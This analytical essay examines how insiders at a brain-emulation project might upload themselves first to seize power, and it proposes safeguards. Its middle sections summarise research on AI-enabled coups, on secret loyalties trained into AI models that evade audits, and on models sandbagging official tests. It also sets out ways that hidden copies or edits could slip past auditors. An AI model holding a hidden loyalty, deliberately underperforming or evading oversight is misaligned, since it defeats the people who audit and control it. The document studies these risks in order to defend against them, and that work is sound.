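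den Otter also considered a scan that produced a copy "utterly useless from the individual's point of view", since the original would not experience what came next. The list's keenest advocate of going first would therefore have refused the only kind of whole-brain scan that anyone knows how to do. Other people might accept it. Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* that some would be willing to lose their brains, because emulations could be productive and, with better virtual bodies, would miss their old ones much less. Still, a destructive scan would put off some of the people who would otherwise be most tempted to seize power.

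Yudkowsky put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people uploaded at one in a billion, and at 1% on extremely optimistic assumptions. He thought even a pessimist should give AI a 10% chance of being benevolent, and concluded that den Otter would do better to support AI. These odds might discourage a member of a mailing list, but the chief executive of an emulation project could have an excellent chance of being among the first six.

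Fear of coming second could also lead people to sabotage their rivals. In another post from that July, den Otter joked that it wouldn't be that hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would be enough, but said somebody else would build the AI a few years later.

### Starting everyone at the same moment

If nobody can trust the first person to upload, a group could try to upload together. In September 1998, den Otter proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would pool their money, watch each other closely, and all upload when the technology was ready. The following year, den Otter said the aim was that nobody should have a head start.

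Cost was one obstacle. Yudkowsky relied on an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle that uploading one person in 2040 would take a Manhattan Project. Ordinary people would have to wait until about 2060. A group that wanted to upload together would therefore have to stop everyone else from uploading for 20 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that this included dictators and everyone on the list. His forecasts of advanced nanotechnology by 2015 and superhuman AI by 2020 were wrong, but 2040 is close to some current forecasts for human emulation. It is also still reasonable to expect the first scan to cost far more than later ones.

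Starting together would not keep the members equal, either. In March 2000, Yudkowsky argued that upgrading a mind is a runaway process, so the first emulation able to rewrite its own code would end up with all the power. In a November 1999 post, he had described a safer way to upgrade himself. Two emulations would take turns modifying each other, with the one being modified suspended, while a third, unmodified one supervised. He wrote that even then, any of the three would probably have a chance to "seize power".

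The value of a head start depends on how fast the emulations run. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that started an hour before the others would gain almost six weeks of extra experience. At five times human speed, the most that djbinder's estimates allow, it would gain five hours. If the first emulations are that slow and can't easily improve themselves, a simultaneous start is much more practical than Yudkowsky thought.

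The group would still need someone to run the upload. Yudkowsky offered to upload den Otter's group, start them all at the same time and take no further part. He also offered to be uploaded as a judge, without being upgraded, or to write an AI to do that job. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the source code, so the group would still have to trust him, but conceded that Yudkowsky could probably be trusted more than most people.

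By March 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a permanent judge, an AI he called the Sysop, which would stay more intelligent than every uploaded person and prevent uploaded people from harming each other. But den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He preferred to have an ordinary computer with no mind of its own run the uploading procedure, after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys. It could upload each person into a separate capsule and shoot the capsules into space. Two days later, he suggested that mutual deterrence might then keep the peace, but admitted that it was not very stable.

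An ordinary computer is the better choice for launching the emulations. A program that starts 20 of them together and keeps them at equal speed could be short enough that each participant could have an engineer of their choice read all of it, which would largely answer den Otter's worry about hidden code. Someone would also have to guard the machines against later changes, and that administrator would be an insider.

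Yudkowsky also argued that even selfish people should prefer an enforced division of the Solar System. If only one member of a group of 1,000 can win, he wrote in his reply to den Otter, each has at most a 0.1% chance, and owning the whole Solar System is not 1,000 times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it. This argument works for people who want wealth or comfort, but not for somebody who wants to rule, because a person with only a thousandth of the power can't command everyone else.

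### A game between two insiders

A simple game shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are invented, so it illustrates the reasoning and is not evidence about real insiders. Two insiders each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to upload or wait:

- If both wait, each gets 3.
- If only one uploads successfully, that insider gets 4 and the other gets 0.
- An insider whose scan fails gets 0, and a rival who waited keeps 3.
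- If both succeed, they fight over power and get 1 each.
- If both upload and only one scan works, the survivor gets 4.

Suppose each insider's scan fails independently with probability q. If the rival waits, uploading is worth 4(1 − q) on average and waiting is worth 3. If the rival uploads, uploading is worth (1 − q)² + 4q(1 − q) on average and waiting is worth 3q, because waiting is safe only if the rival's scan fails.

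| Chance that a scan fails | If the rival waits | If the rival uploads | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Upload 3.6, wait 3 | Upload 1.17, wait 0.3 | Upload |
| 35% | Upload 2.6, wait 3 | Upload 1.33, wait 1.05 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% | Upload 2, wait 3 | Upload 1.25, wait 1.5 | Wait |

Uploading is always better when the chance of failure is below 25%, and waiting is always better when it is above about 43%. In between, each insider does best by doing what the other does. The temptation to upload therefore grows as the procedure becomes more reliable. Early on, the danger of the scan keeps both insiders waiting. Once engineers have reduced the risk to 10%, both upload and get 1.17 each, although they would have had 3 if both had waited.

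Two insiders who would both be content to wait could still race to upload because each fears the other will. Suppose neither wants to rule, so that a lone success is worth only 3, the same as if both had waited. Neither has any reason to upload if the other is certain to wait. But at a 10% chance of failure, each does better by uploading if they think there is more than a 28% chance that the other will.

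The result also depends on how badly the winner would treat the loser. At a 10% chance of failure, an insider would do better to let a rival go first if they could expect to get 1 instead of 0 when the rival succeeded. This is a numerical version of Yudkowsky's second-wave argument. It requires surprisingly little charity from the winner, since 1 is only a third of what each has if both wait, but the insiders have to believe in that charity beforehand.

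Illness makes uploading more attractive. If a dying insider values waiting at 1 instead of 3, uploading is better even with a failure rate of almost 75%. An elderly founder might therefore accept a procedure that younger colleagues considered too dangerous.

### Project leaders who used themselves as subjects

Insiders have often put themselves first in research, sometimes against the rules. In 2001 the company Celera Genomics published a draft of the human genome, which it said came from anonymous donors. A year later Craig Venter, who had led the company, revealed that most of the DNA was his own. Celera's scientific advisers had approved an anonymous selection process, and some were disappointed that Venter had bypassed it. The public Human Genome Project, by contrast, barred its staff from donating. Celera's case is the closest precedent for an insider swapping specimens, because the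 public didn't know for a year that most of the genome was Venter's.

The Personal Genome Project openly started with insiders. Its founder, the Harvard geneticist George Church, was one of the first ten volunteers, who agreed to publish their genetic and medical data under their own names. The project wanted its first subjects to know enough genetics to understand the risks. An ethics board might likewise favour insiders for the first human emulation, because few outsiders could give properly informed consent.

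Doctors have taken greater physical risks. In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a young German surgeon, wanted to push a thin tube through a vein into his own heart, though his superior had forbidden the experiment. The nurse who controlled the instruments he needed agreed to help if she could be the subject. He pretended to accept, strapped her to a table, and then put the tube into his own arm. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed bacteria to show that they cause stomach inflammation. Both men later won Nobel Prizes. Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, died in 1885 after having himself infected with material from a patient's wart.

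In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes of his own design in his brain, after American regulators had stopped him from using them in more patients. The operation left him temporarily unable to speak normally.

These cases make it plausible that an insider would accept serious danger, mislead a colleague or travel abroad to avoid a regulator. They are much weaker evidence that an insider would upload to gain power. Venter learned about his own genes, but sequencing his genome gave him no authority over anyone else. Marshall's experiment would have been just as useful if another doctor had swallowed the bacteria first, whereas an insider who wants power would lose most of the benefit by going second. Curious scientists also usually want to publish their results, and an insider who concealed a successful emulation would be behaving differently from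 nearly all of these people.

The precedents are also a biased sample. People remember the surgeon who put a tube into his own heart, but not the many who considered something similar and decided against it. Most self-experimenters also had good reason to expect to survive, while anyone who undergoes a destructive scan gives up their body even if the procedure works.

### Whether power makes people more selfish

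An insider who went first out of curiosity or fear might still become more selfish once the emulation had power. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people small amounts of power and watched how they used it.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which appointed leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive. A leader could choose an option that benefited the group, or one that reduced the group's total but increased the leader's own earnings. The experiments varied how many followers each leader had and how much choice the leader had over the payouts. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers, and also when they had more options.

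The second study, by Bendahan and colleagues, followed 240 participants over time. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone at the start. More honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. This counts against the plan to upload trusted insiders. An emulation's hormones would be software settings, so engineers could in principle lower its testosterone, but the study doesn't show that this would help.

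Other experiments had less consistent results. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reported five studies with 1,366 participants, using tasks in which people could earn money by cheating and questions about breaking Covid rules. Different kinds of power had inconsistent effects on dishonesty. Dominance, a personality trait of people who like to control others, predicted dishonesty more reliably and helped explain why people in powerful jobs were more dishonest. Dominant people were also overrepresented in positions of power, which suggests that the link may exist more because dishonest people rise to power than because power makes people dishonest. A research summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a consistent link between feeling powerful and various kinds of cheating, but adds that power can also make people more diligent and forgiving.

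None of these participants could copy themselves or take over a state, and the sums of money were small, so the results are weak evidence about an emulation with a data centre. Still, the two explanations have different implications for a project. If power corrupts, even a well-chosen insider could become dangerous after uploading, whereas if dominant people seek power, those who volunteer may already be dangerous.

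Suppose, for illustration, that one insider in ten would abuse the power of an emulation, and that such people are five times as likely as their colleagues to insist on going first. Of those who insist, 36% would be potential abusers. A project that drew lots among all its insiders would have a 10% chance of picking a potential abuser.

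## What studies of power grabs at AI developers imply

An insider who uploads first and wants power still has to take it from other people. Nobody has tried this with emulations, but researchers have studied how the leaders of an AI company or a government might do it with AI. The main analysis is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group seizes power by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters.

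The analysis concerns future AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, so its scenarios are forecasts. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workforces that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. Each has a rough counterpart in an emulation project, but the parallels are inferences, because the analysis covers AI systems, not copied people.

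### Why coups have needed so many people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one by one, such as by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Military coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies, where executive coups are a more realistic danger.

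A military coup can succeed with few soldiers. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. They may also call the commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed, which seems true if nobody objects. A tenth of the army could win this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because the others can't safely find out that they agree with each other.

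Plotters also need cooperation after they seize power. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing people who refuse to work for the new rulers.

Replacing even some of the conspirators with machines would help a plot a great deal. Suppose a plot needs 30 people and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 30 do so is 21%. If machines could reliably do 20 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining 10 people all go along would be 60%.

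Copies of an insider might be especially good at creating the expectation of victory that Singh describes. Fifty copies of a general, each with the general's memories of the officers, could phone 50 of them at once and tell each that the others had joined. But the copies would still need soldiers or robots to guard the radio station.

### Workforces that obey one leader

Forethought's first risk factor is that institutions might replace staff with AI systems that obey a single person. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. In one scenario, an AI company trains a system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue that this would harm productivity. In another, a military in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes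 priority.

Davidson told AXRP that a head of state could use military robots to stage a coup without a brilliant AI strategist. In his scenario, the president insists during a crisis with a rival country that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers supposedly do, and defeats anyone who objects. The president then starts to ignore the courts and uses the robots to clear away protesters. The coup may succeed even if only 10% of the robots are loyal, as long as the other 90% do nothing in the constitutional crisis.

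Copies of the leader wouldn't need loyalty training because they would already share the leader's aims. Shulman made a related point about a ruler who staffs an army with copies. The leader could also better predict how the copies would behave. Forethought notes that plotters have to work out who will support them, and that this may be difficult with AI systems whose developers never trained them on coup attempts. To predict a copy's behavior, an insider can at least ask what they would do in its place, although people often misjudge how they would act under pressure.

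Copies would cost too much to use as soldiers, however. djbinder estimates that each emulation would need 20,000 H100-equivalents, so having a separate copy control each of 100 drones would take two million chips and cost $4 million an hour. By the same estimate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations. Forethought estimates that a single AI company could run 1 to 10 billion AI workers by 2030, if each needs no more computing than a human brain. An insider could therefore use copies as commanders, but would need ordinary AI or people to carry out most of their orders.

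A leader would also find copies harder to justify in public than obedient military robots. The robots can pass for ordinary equipment, and a president can claim a legal right to command them. Putting 50 copies of the president in charge of government agencies would look like a coup from the start.

### Secret loyalties and hidden copies

If society prevents leaders from openly demanding obedient AI, someone might secretly build the obedience in. In Forethought's fictional example, the head of a US government AI project replaces human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into every later generation, including the systems that run military drones. Outside testers don't detect it because their technology is too far behind. Eventually he orders combat robots to surround the White House.

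Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a later paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a *secret loyalty* as an undisclosed orientation toward a particular actor's interests that someone has intentionally given to an AI model. Such loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. They range from a fixed response triggered by a fixed phrase to a model that constantly judges how best to help its principal, the actor it serves. An emulation of an insider would be at this second extreme as soon as it started running, because it would have the insider's aims in every situation.

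Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how easily auditors could find a loyalty near the simple end. They trained three sizes of the open AI model Qwen-2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help a certain politician. They learned to refuse when the user lacked such views or the views favoured another politician. On 200 new conversations that met both conditions, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the extreme views were missing and at most 1% when the politician was different.

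The audits used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer for it. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of 3,150 replies across seven trained models revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the politician's name, most attempts still failed, and the most successful technique worked 17% of the time on one model.

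Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When one in eight conversations belonged to the attack, five of the seven that got the worst rating were part of it. When only one in 32 belonged to the attack, three conversations got the worst rating and one of them was part of it. These samples are very small, but an investigator might need only one example to start looking further. Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data.

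In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of problems. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which was a secret loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times and made ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less, which is discouraging for Lamerton and Roger's hope that auditors who can look inside a model will do better. The success rates also cover all 14 behaviours, including flattery, which is much easier to notice in conversation than a loyalty that rarely activates.

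Some people worry that building disloyal models also teaches attackers how to do it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* includes one author's reply that researchers could publish what they learn from such models without explaining how they made them.

Insiders in an emulation project could create the equivalent of an AI's secret loyalty by secretly scanning one of their own, or by running an unrecorded copy of somebody the project had openly uploaded. In both cases, auditors who knew whose brain the emulation came from would know whose interests it might serve, which is the information that helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors. Checking whose brain was scanned would correspond to checking an AI's training data.

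Searching the emulation for a secret loyalty might not help, though. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a model loyal to someone must represent that person differently from everyone else and give their interests special status, so auditors could search for this pattern. But nearly every human gives their own interests special status, so the same search would flag honest emulations too.

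*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that planting a loyalty from outside the training process leaves evidence in logs, training data, and the history of changes to the code and the model. An unrecorded copy of an emulation would also leave less evidence of this kind. It runs the same file as the authorised copies, so comparing the files would show nothing wrong. But an unrecorded copy might occupy thousands of chips, while a secret loyalty needs no extra hardware because it is part of a model that everyone already uses. Auditors would have a better chance of finding an unrecorded copy by accounting for every machine than by questioning the emulations.

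Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy at an AI company would include both the team that gives a model its personality and the team that tests it. Similarly, the most useful accomplice for an administrator at an emulation project who starts unrecorded copies would be the person who audits the computers.

### Exclusive access to the scanner

Forethought's third risk factor is that only a few people might have access to the most powerful AI. Forethought expects fewer projects to stay at the frontier as costs rise, AI speeds up AI research, and governments merge projects for security. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. If that happened, a project with a four-month lead would be far ahead of its rivals.

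The same analysis lists some trends that work against concentration. Each year, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 2.5, but the computing needed to match a given level of performance falls by a factor of three, so poorer groups can often catch up within a year or two. More than 20 groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Forethought considers these trends weaker than the pressures toward concentration, but they are a good reason not to assume that a single developer will dominate.

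Power could also become concentrated inside a project. Many employees of AI companies can use new models months before the public can, often without the usual safety restrictions. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous, but it also expects chief executives to demand unmonitored access for themselves. Once AI systems do the research, companies may no longer employ the human researchers who needed access. A few executives could then hide how capable their AI is, and a model secretly loyal to them could help by deliberately doing badly on official tests.

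The first emulation project might begin with the concentration of power that Forethought fears in AI. It would have the only working scanner for human brains, and a few people might control both the scanner and the project's computers. A rival would have to build its own huge scanning plant or steal a finished emulation. The need for a plant could make the lead last longer than a lead in AI, and a rival that stole an emulation of the insider would be running a copy of its opponent.

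A lead in brain emulation would be less useful than a lead in AI, however. Forethought is worried about exclusive access to abilities that no human has, while copies of a good engineer would have the engineer's abilities and perhaps more time. The copies might control the project without being any better than the original at persuading generals or designing weapons. An insider who also had exclusive access to superhuman AI would be far more dangerous, but most of the danger would come from the AI.

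### Objections to the coup analysis

Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked whether a weapons manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no example, and explained that the manufacturer would need pilots, whom the military trains to respect the law, and would need to collude with the other suppliers. He argued that neither obstacle would remain if one dominant AI company built autonomous weapons. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on forecasts about market dominance and autonomous weapons, and an emulation project doesn't make weapons.

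Davidson also thinks that a coup by an AI company faces obstacles that a head of state would avoid. Hundreds of different AI systems, rather than one model, would run the drones and hundreds of other kinds of equipment, and it might be impossible to give a small group hidden control of them all. Unlike a head of state who openly demands obedience, the company would also have to worry about discovery for years, because someone could invent a better test and try it on a stored copy of an old model.

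Stored copies would be even more damaging evidence against an emulated plotter. A saved state would contain memories of the plan, and investigators could run and question it repeatedly. This would raise serious moral objections, but an insider couldn't count on investigators to respect them. The plotters would therefore want to destroy old saved states, although they would need some to replace copies that failed or changed their minds.

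Filan objected that the plotters might be afraid of their own AI. If a company can train an AI to hide its loyalty from outsiders, the AI might also be hiding its real aims from the company. A chief executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of this. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outside auditors, and that executives who had already decided to release the AI had presumably accepted the risk. But he conceded that plotters would probably need to spread their AI through the military faster than they otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could hold them back.

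This fear is one of the best reasons for an insider to have uploaded copies of themselves supervise AI systems. The copies could still quarrel over who should rule, but the insider would at least understand what they wanted.

A more uncomfortable objection is that a human coup might prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, which could be worse. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and a human takeover only a tenth of it. A coup that was certain to prevent an AI takeover would then be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. The usual reply is that a coup probably wouldn't prevent one, because the plotters would have to hand a lot of power to AI systems and couldn't ask many humans to watch those systems, since most humans would oppose the coup. Uploaded plotters could have copies of themselves do some of the watching, which weakens this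 reply a little. But 50 copies could hardly supervise a billion AI workers, and it is only a guess that human rule would be a tenth as bad.

### How copies differ from AI systems

The table compares AI systems and emulations as tools for an insider. The number of AI systems is an estimate that assumes 100 chips per system, and the number of emulations comes from djbinder's analysis.

| | AI systems | Copies of the insider |
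|---|---|---|
| Where loyalty comes from | Training | The insider's own aims |
| Number on a million chips | At least 10,000 | About 50 |
| Abilities | Possibly superhuman in many fields | Those of one person |
| Knowledge of the insider's life | Whatever the insider provides | Nearly everything up to the scan |
| If other people discover the loyalty | They can try to retrain the system | They have to stop the copy or edit a person |
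| What happens to the insider | Stays alive and in office | Dies if the scan is destructive |

Copies have a strong advantage over AI systems because they would know the insider's passwords, which colleagues owe the insider favours, and how the insider usually begins an email. An AI system could learn much of this from records, but not what nobody wrote down. Colleagues might follow a copy's instructions for weeks without realising that they were no longer dealing with the original.

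It would also be hard to change a copy's loyalties. Developers who discover a disloyal AI can try to retrain it, though Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which hidden behaviours survived safety training. Restoring an earlier version of the emulation wouldn't help if the insider already wanted power before the scan. Changing the copy's aims would mean changing the person, which some authorities would refuse to do even to a criminal.

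Because copies are persons, however, they may also object to the plan. A copy might decide that the plot is wrong, or prefer a quiet life to serving another copy's ambitions. It would remember the whole plot and could report it to the police. If courts recognised emulations as persons, it could also ask for protection from deletion in return for testimony. A well-trained AI system might be less likely to defect, and its testimony might carry less weight if it did.

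Copying insiders also changes the threat they pose. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes an insider as someone who has legitimate access and knows the system well, but is limited to their own access and expertise and risks criminal prosecution. Copies would have the same access and expertise but many more hours to use them. Prosecution might deter them less, because a court can't punish an original who has died, and a prison sentence means little to a copy that expects to exist for only a few weeks.

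Dying would be a much bigger problem for a head of state, because an executive coup relies on the legal powers of the office, and those powers would normally end with the officeholder's death. If a president underwent a destructive scan, the vice-president would take over, and the emulation would hold no office. A chief executive would similarly lose the job, and their shares would pass to their heirs. The insider could avoid this only by hiding the death or by first getting the law to treat an emulation as the same person as its original. A leader who wanted to stay in office could upload a trusted aide instead, but would then have to worry about the loyalty of every copy of the aide.

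## Safeguards inside an emulation project

A project could stop insiders from uploading themselves or a trusted aide first by refusing to scan anyone connected with it. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy propose excluding everyone who works on the research "in any capacity", and their families.

They argue that staff would feel pressure to volunteer, and that researchers could not stay objective while emulating a friend, colleague or relative. Neither reason concerns seizing power. They do fear that an emulation might turn against people, but their remedy is to choose someone kind to emulate. These reasons affect when a project would make an exception. Nobody is pressuring a chief executive who demands to be scanned, so a project that adopted the rule to protect its staff might waive it for the person it most needs to stop.

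### The genome project's donor rule

The three took their rule from the Human Genome Project, which they say prohibited laboratory staff from donating DNA. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*, issued in August 1996 by the heads of the two US government genome programmes, only recommended that laboratories not recruit donors from their own staff, "including the principal investigator". The reasons given were that staff might feel pressure to donate, their identities would be more likely to leak, and the choice might look elitist. The recommendation did not extend to relatives. A summary for researchers, Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996), uses the word "discouraged".

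DNA sequencing offers a precedent for insiders going first. The National Research Council's *Handling Genetic Data in the Laboratory* (1998) recounts that, just before large-scale sequencing began, researchers noticed that almost all their DNA came from four people, at least two of whom worked at laboratories that supplied it. This seems to have happened through convenience rather than ambition, so an emulation project with no rule about whom to scan might also drift into scanning its own people.

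Pieter de Jong's laboratory in Buffalo, New York, collected replacement samples. It advertised in newspapers and on the radio, attracted five or six hundred volunteers, and took the first ten men and ten women whom genetic counsellors approved. It paid them in cash to avoid a paper trail, removed the names from their blood samples, and chose one man and one woman at random. Each of the 20 knew only that there was a 10% chance their DNA had been used.

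A draw like this would be a serious obstacle to an insider, since few people would build a plot around a 10% chance. But whoever runs the draw could rig it, and with de Jong's level of secrecy nobody could have found out. Secrecy couldn't keep the emulation anonymous anyway, because the emulation would know its own name. An emulation project would do better to hold the draw in public and confirm the winner's identity with a genetic test.

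The funding agencies could also enforce the genome guidance on researchers who wanted government money to prepare new DNA samples, because those researchers needed the agencies to approve their recruitment plans. The agencies had no such power over a privately funded company like Craig Venter's Celera. A private emulation project could similarly ignore its government's advice.

### Choosing an outsider

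Feygin and colleagues would find an outsider in three stages. The project would advertise worldwide, and applicants would supply their medical history and a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. It would turn away anyone younger than 21 or older than 65, and anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for a violent crime. The remaining applicants would take personality tests, made long and a bit tedious to put off people who weren't very interested. Finally, a small group would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could afford.

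The tests are supposed to find people who care about others and are not strongly motivated by power. This is a sensible aim, but an ambitious applicant could work out which answers to give. Tedious tests also favour people who badly want to be uploaded, who may be the people a project should worry about most. The residential stage would be harder to fake, but after months of living together the researchers would be friends with the candidates and lose the objectivity that the ban on uploading staff was supposed to protect. The paper also leaves open who makes the final choice. If the research team does, insiders can't be uploaded but can still pick someone loyal to them.

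The ban would make it harder to follow another of the paper's recommendations, which is that the first person uploaded should have experience in AI research and understand its dangers. Ideally, a whole team of AI safety researchers would be uploaded at the same time, so that the others could deal with one who went rogue. But a project to emulate safety researchers would presumably employ some, and the ban would exclude them. The project could recruit from universities and rival companies instead, but the field is small, and many of those people would have worked with its staff.

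The ban also needs clearer limits. "In any capacity" probably includes the chief executive, but may not include the minister who funds the project or the owner of the data centre. An engineer could also resign and apply the next day. One suggestion is to exclude anyone who has been an insider in the past five years, whether or not the project employed them. Even then, administrators could still alter or secretly copy the outsider's emulation, because the ban would determine only whose brain the project scans.

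### Borrowing safeguards from AI developers

Forethought recommends several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. Most of them would need changes before an emulation project could use them.

A rule against misuse is easier to build into an AI system than into an emulation, because developers can train a model to refuse, while training an emulation to refuse would mean editing a person. Forethought wants AI developers to specify that their models must follow the law, and that models doing AI research must refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty. An emulation project would have to rely on rules for people instead, such as a ban on starting copies for private purposes. The person being scanned could sign a contract beforehand, though Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would bind an emulation that had no part in signing it. Written rules would help against a manager who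 gradually slides into misuse, because any engineer could cite them, but they would not stop a chief executive who can rewrite them.

Forethought recommends looking for secret loyalties in an AI by auditing the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The equivalents for an emulation are the running software, the brain tissue, and the programs that turned the tissue into software. Auditors could match the tissue to the donor's DNA and record a digital fingerprint of each saved state, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose a technician who swapped specimens or an engineer who edited a saved state. But a running emulation's fingerprint would change whenever it learned something, so an engineer could hide an edit by making it while the emulation was running. An audit also wouldn't help against an insider whom the project openly chose to emulate,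 because the emulation would match the approved donor.

Forethought also wants developers to share information about how they use their computers. If an emulation project sent a continuous record of every job to an outside body, an administrator who started an extra copy could not delete the entry but could still label it falsely. An electricity meter would provide a separate check. The 20,000 chips that djbinder estimates for one emulation would draw 14 megawatts at about 700 watts each. But the meter would show only that the chips were busy, so a copy disguised as an AI training job would look normal. Hidden copies would also become harder to notice as emulation needed less computing power. A chief executive might declare some of the machines confidential instead of disguising a copy.

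Requiring several people to approve each new copy would stop an administrator from making one alone. A project could split the digital key to an emulation's saved state among five people so that any three could unlock it together. If each had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least three would join would be just under 1%. But their choices would not be independent if they all worked for the same chief executive, who could also replace anyone who refused. Forethought therefore wants security that is robust even against senior executives.

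Emulation creates another problem for shared keys. If a project uploaded one of its key-holders, every copy would remember that person's passwords. A careful project would cancel the credentials of anyone it was about to scan, and count all copies of one person as a single approver.

Sharing access to emulations with outsiders could backfire. Forethought recommends sharing access to powerful AI so that a small group can't monopolise it. But if the first emulation is of a plotter, giving copies to a university, a ministry and a rival company would put the plotter inside all three. It would be safer to let outsiders set tasks for emulations that stay in one well-monitored place. This would prevent an executive from keeping all of the emulations' work private, but not from reserving most of the machines for private use.

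Whistleblowers may be the best defence against a chief executive, since they don't need the executive's permission to talk. If ten people know about a plot and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 97%. If only two people know, the same protection raises it from 19% to 51%. Whistleblower protection therefore works best while a project still needs a large staff. It would work less well against an official who can classify the project and make talking about it a crime.

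Emulations could be whistleblowers too, but they can't leave the project to report wrongdoing. A project could give each of them a line to an outside ombudsman that administrators can't cut. It could also keep a saved state of any emulation that complains, so that deleting the emulation wouldn't silence it.

### When the chief executive can change the rules

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that they could still reduce the risk substantially. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight. Others become harder to remove once they work well and people understand the reasons for them. Leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. This last argument seems right for a founder who is curious about uploading and has no fixed plan, but it is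 less reassuring about someone who joined the project to take it over.

A project could plausibly restrain its chief executive by putting its rules in documents that the executive can't change alone, though this is untested. If the ban on scanning insiders is also a condition of the project's grant and of its contract with the data centre, the executive has to persuade two other organisations to lift it. The project could also announce any rule change immediately but wait 90 days before applying it, which would give staff and funders time to object. It would have to adopt this waiting period early, because once copies were running at ten times human speed, 90 days would give them the equivalent of almost two and a half years to prepare.

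A head of state would be harder to restrain, because the funding agency and the police may both answer to that person. Only courts, a legislature or foreign partners with a share in the project could refuse the leader's demands. An international consortium would help if each country controlled something the others needed, such as the scanner, the stored brains or the computers.

### Custody, registers and speed limits

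Some safeguards make sense only for emulation. Those that follow are mostly suggestions rather than published proposals, and nobody has tested them.

An institution outside the project could hold the preserved brains and finished scans, and release one only after checking the donor's identity and the necessary approvals. As a partial precedent, the genome guidance encouraged laboratories to let separate genetics units recruit donors and supply coded samples, so that the laboratories never learned who the donors were. Independent custody would stop a freezer technician from swapping specimens and an executive from arranging an unofficial scan. But once the project had a running emulation, it could save the emulation's state and copy it, so the custodian would have to control saved states as well.

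In a more ambitious version, two institutions would each run half of the emulated brain, so that neither could run a copy alone and either could stop it. The halves would have to exchange signals constantly. By djbinder's figures, each step of a simulation running at human speed leaves 89 microseconds for communication, enough for light to travel about 18 kilometres through optical fibre, so the two institutions could be in different parts of the same city. At five times human speed, only nine microseconds are left, and the buildings would have to be less than two kilometres apart. Distance would then limit the emulation's speed, unless engineers found a way to exchange signals less often.

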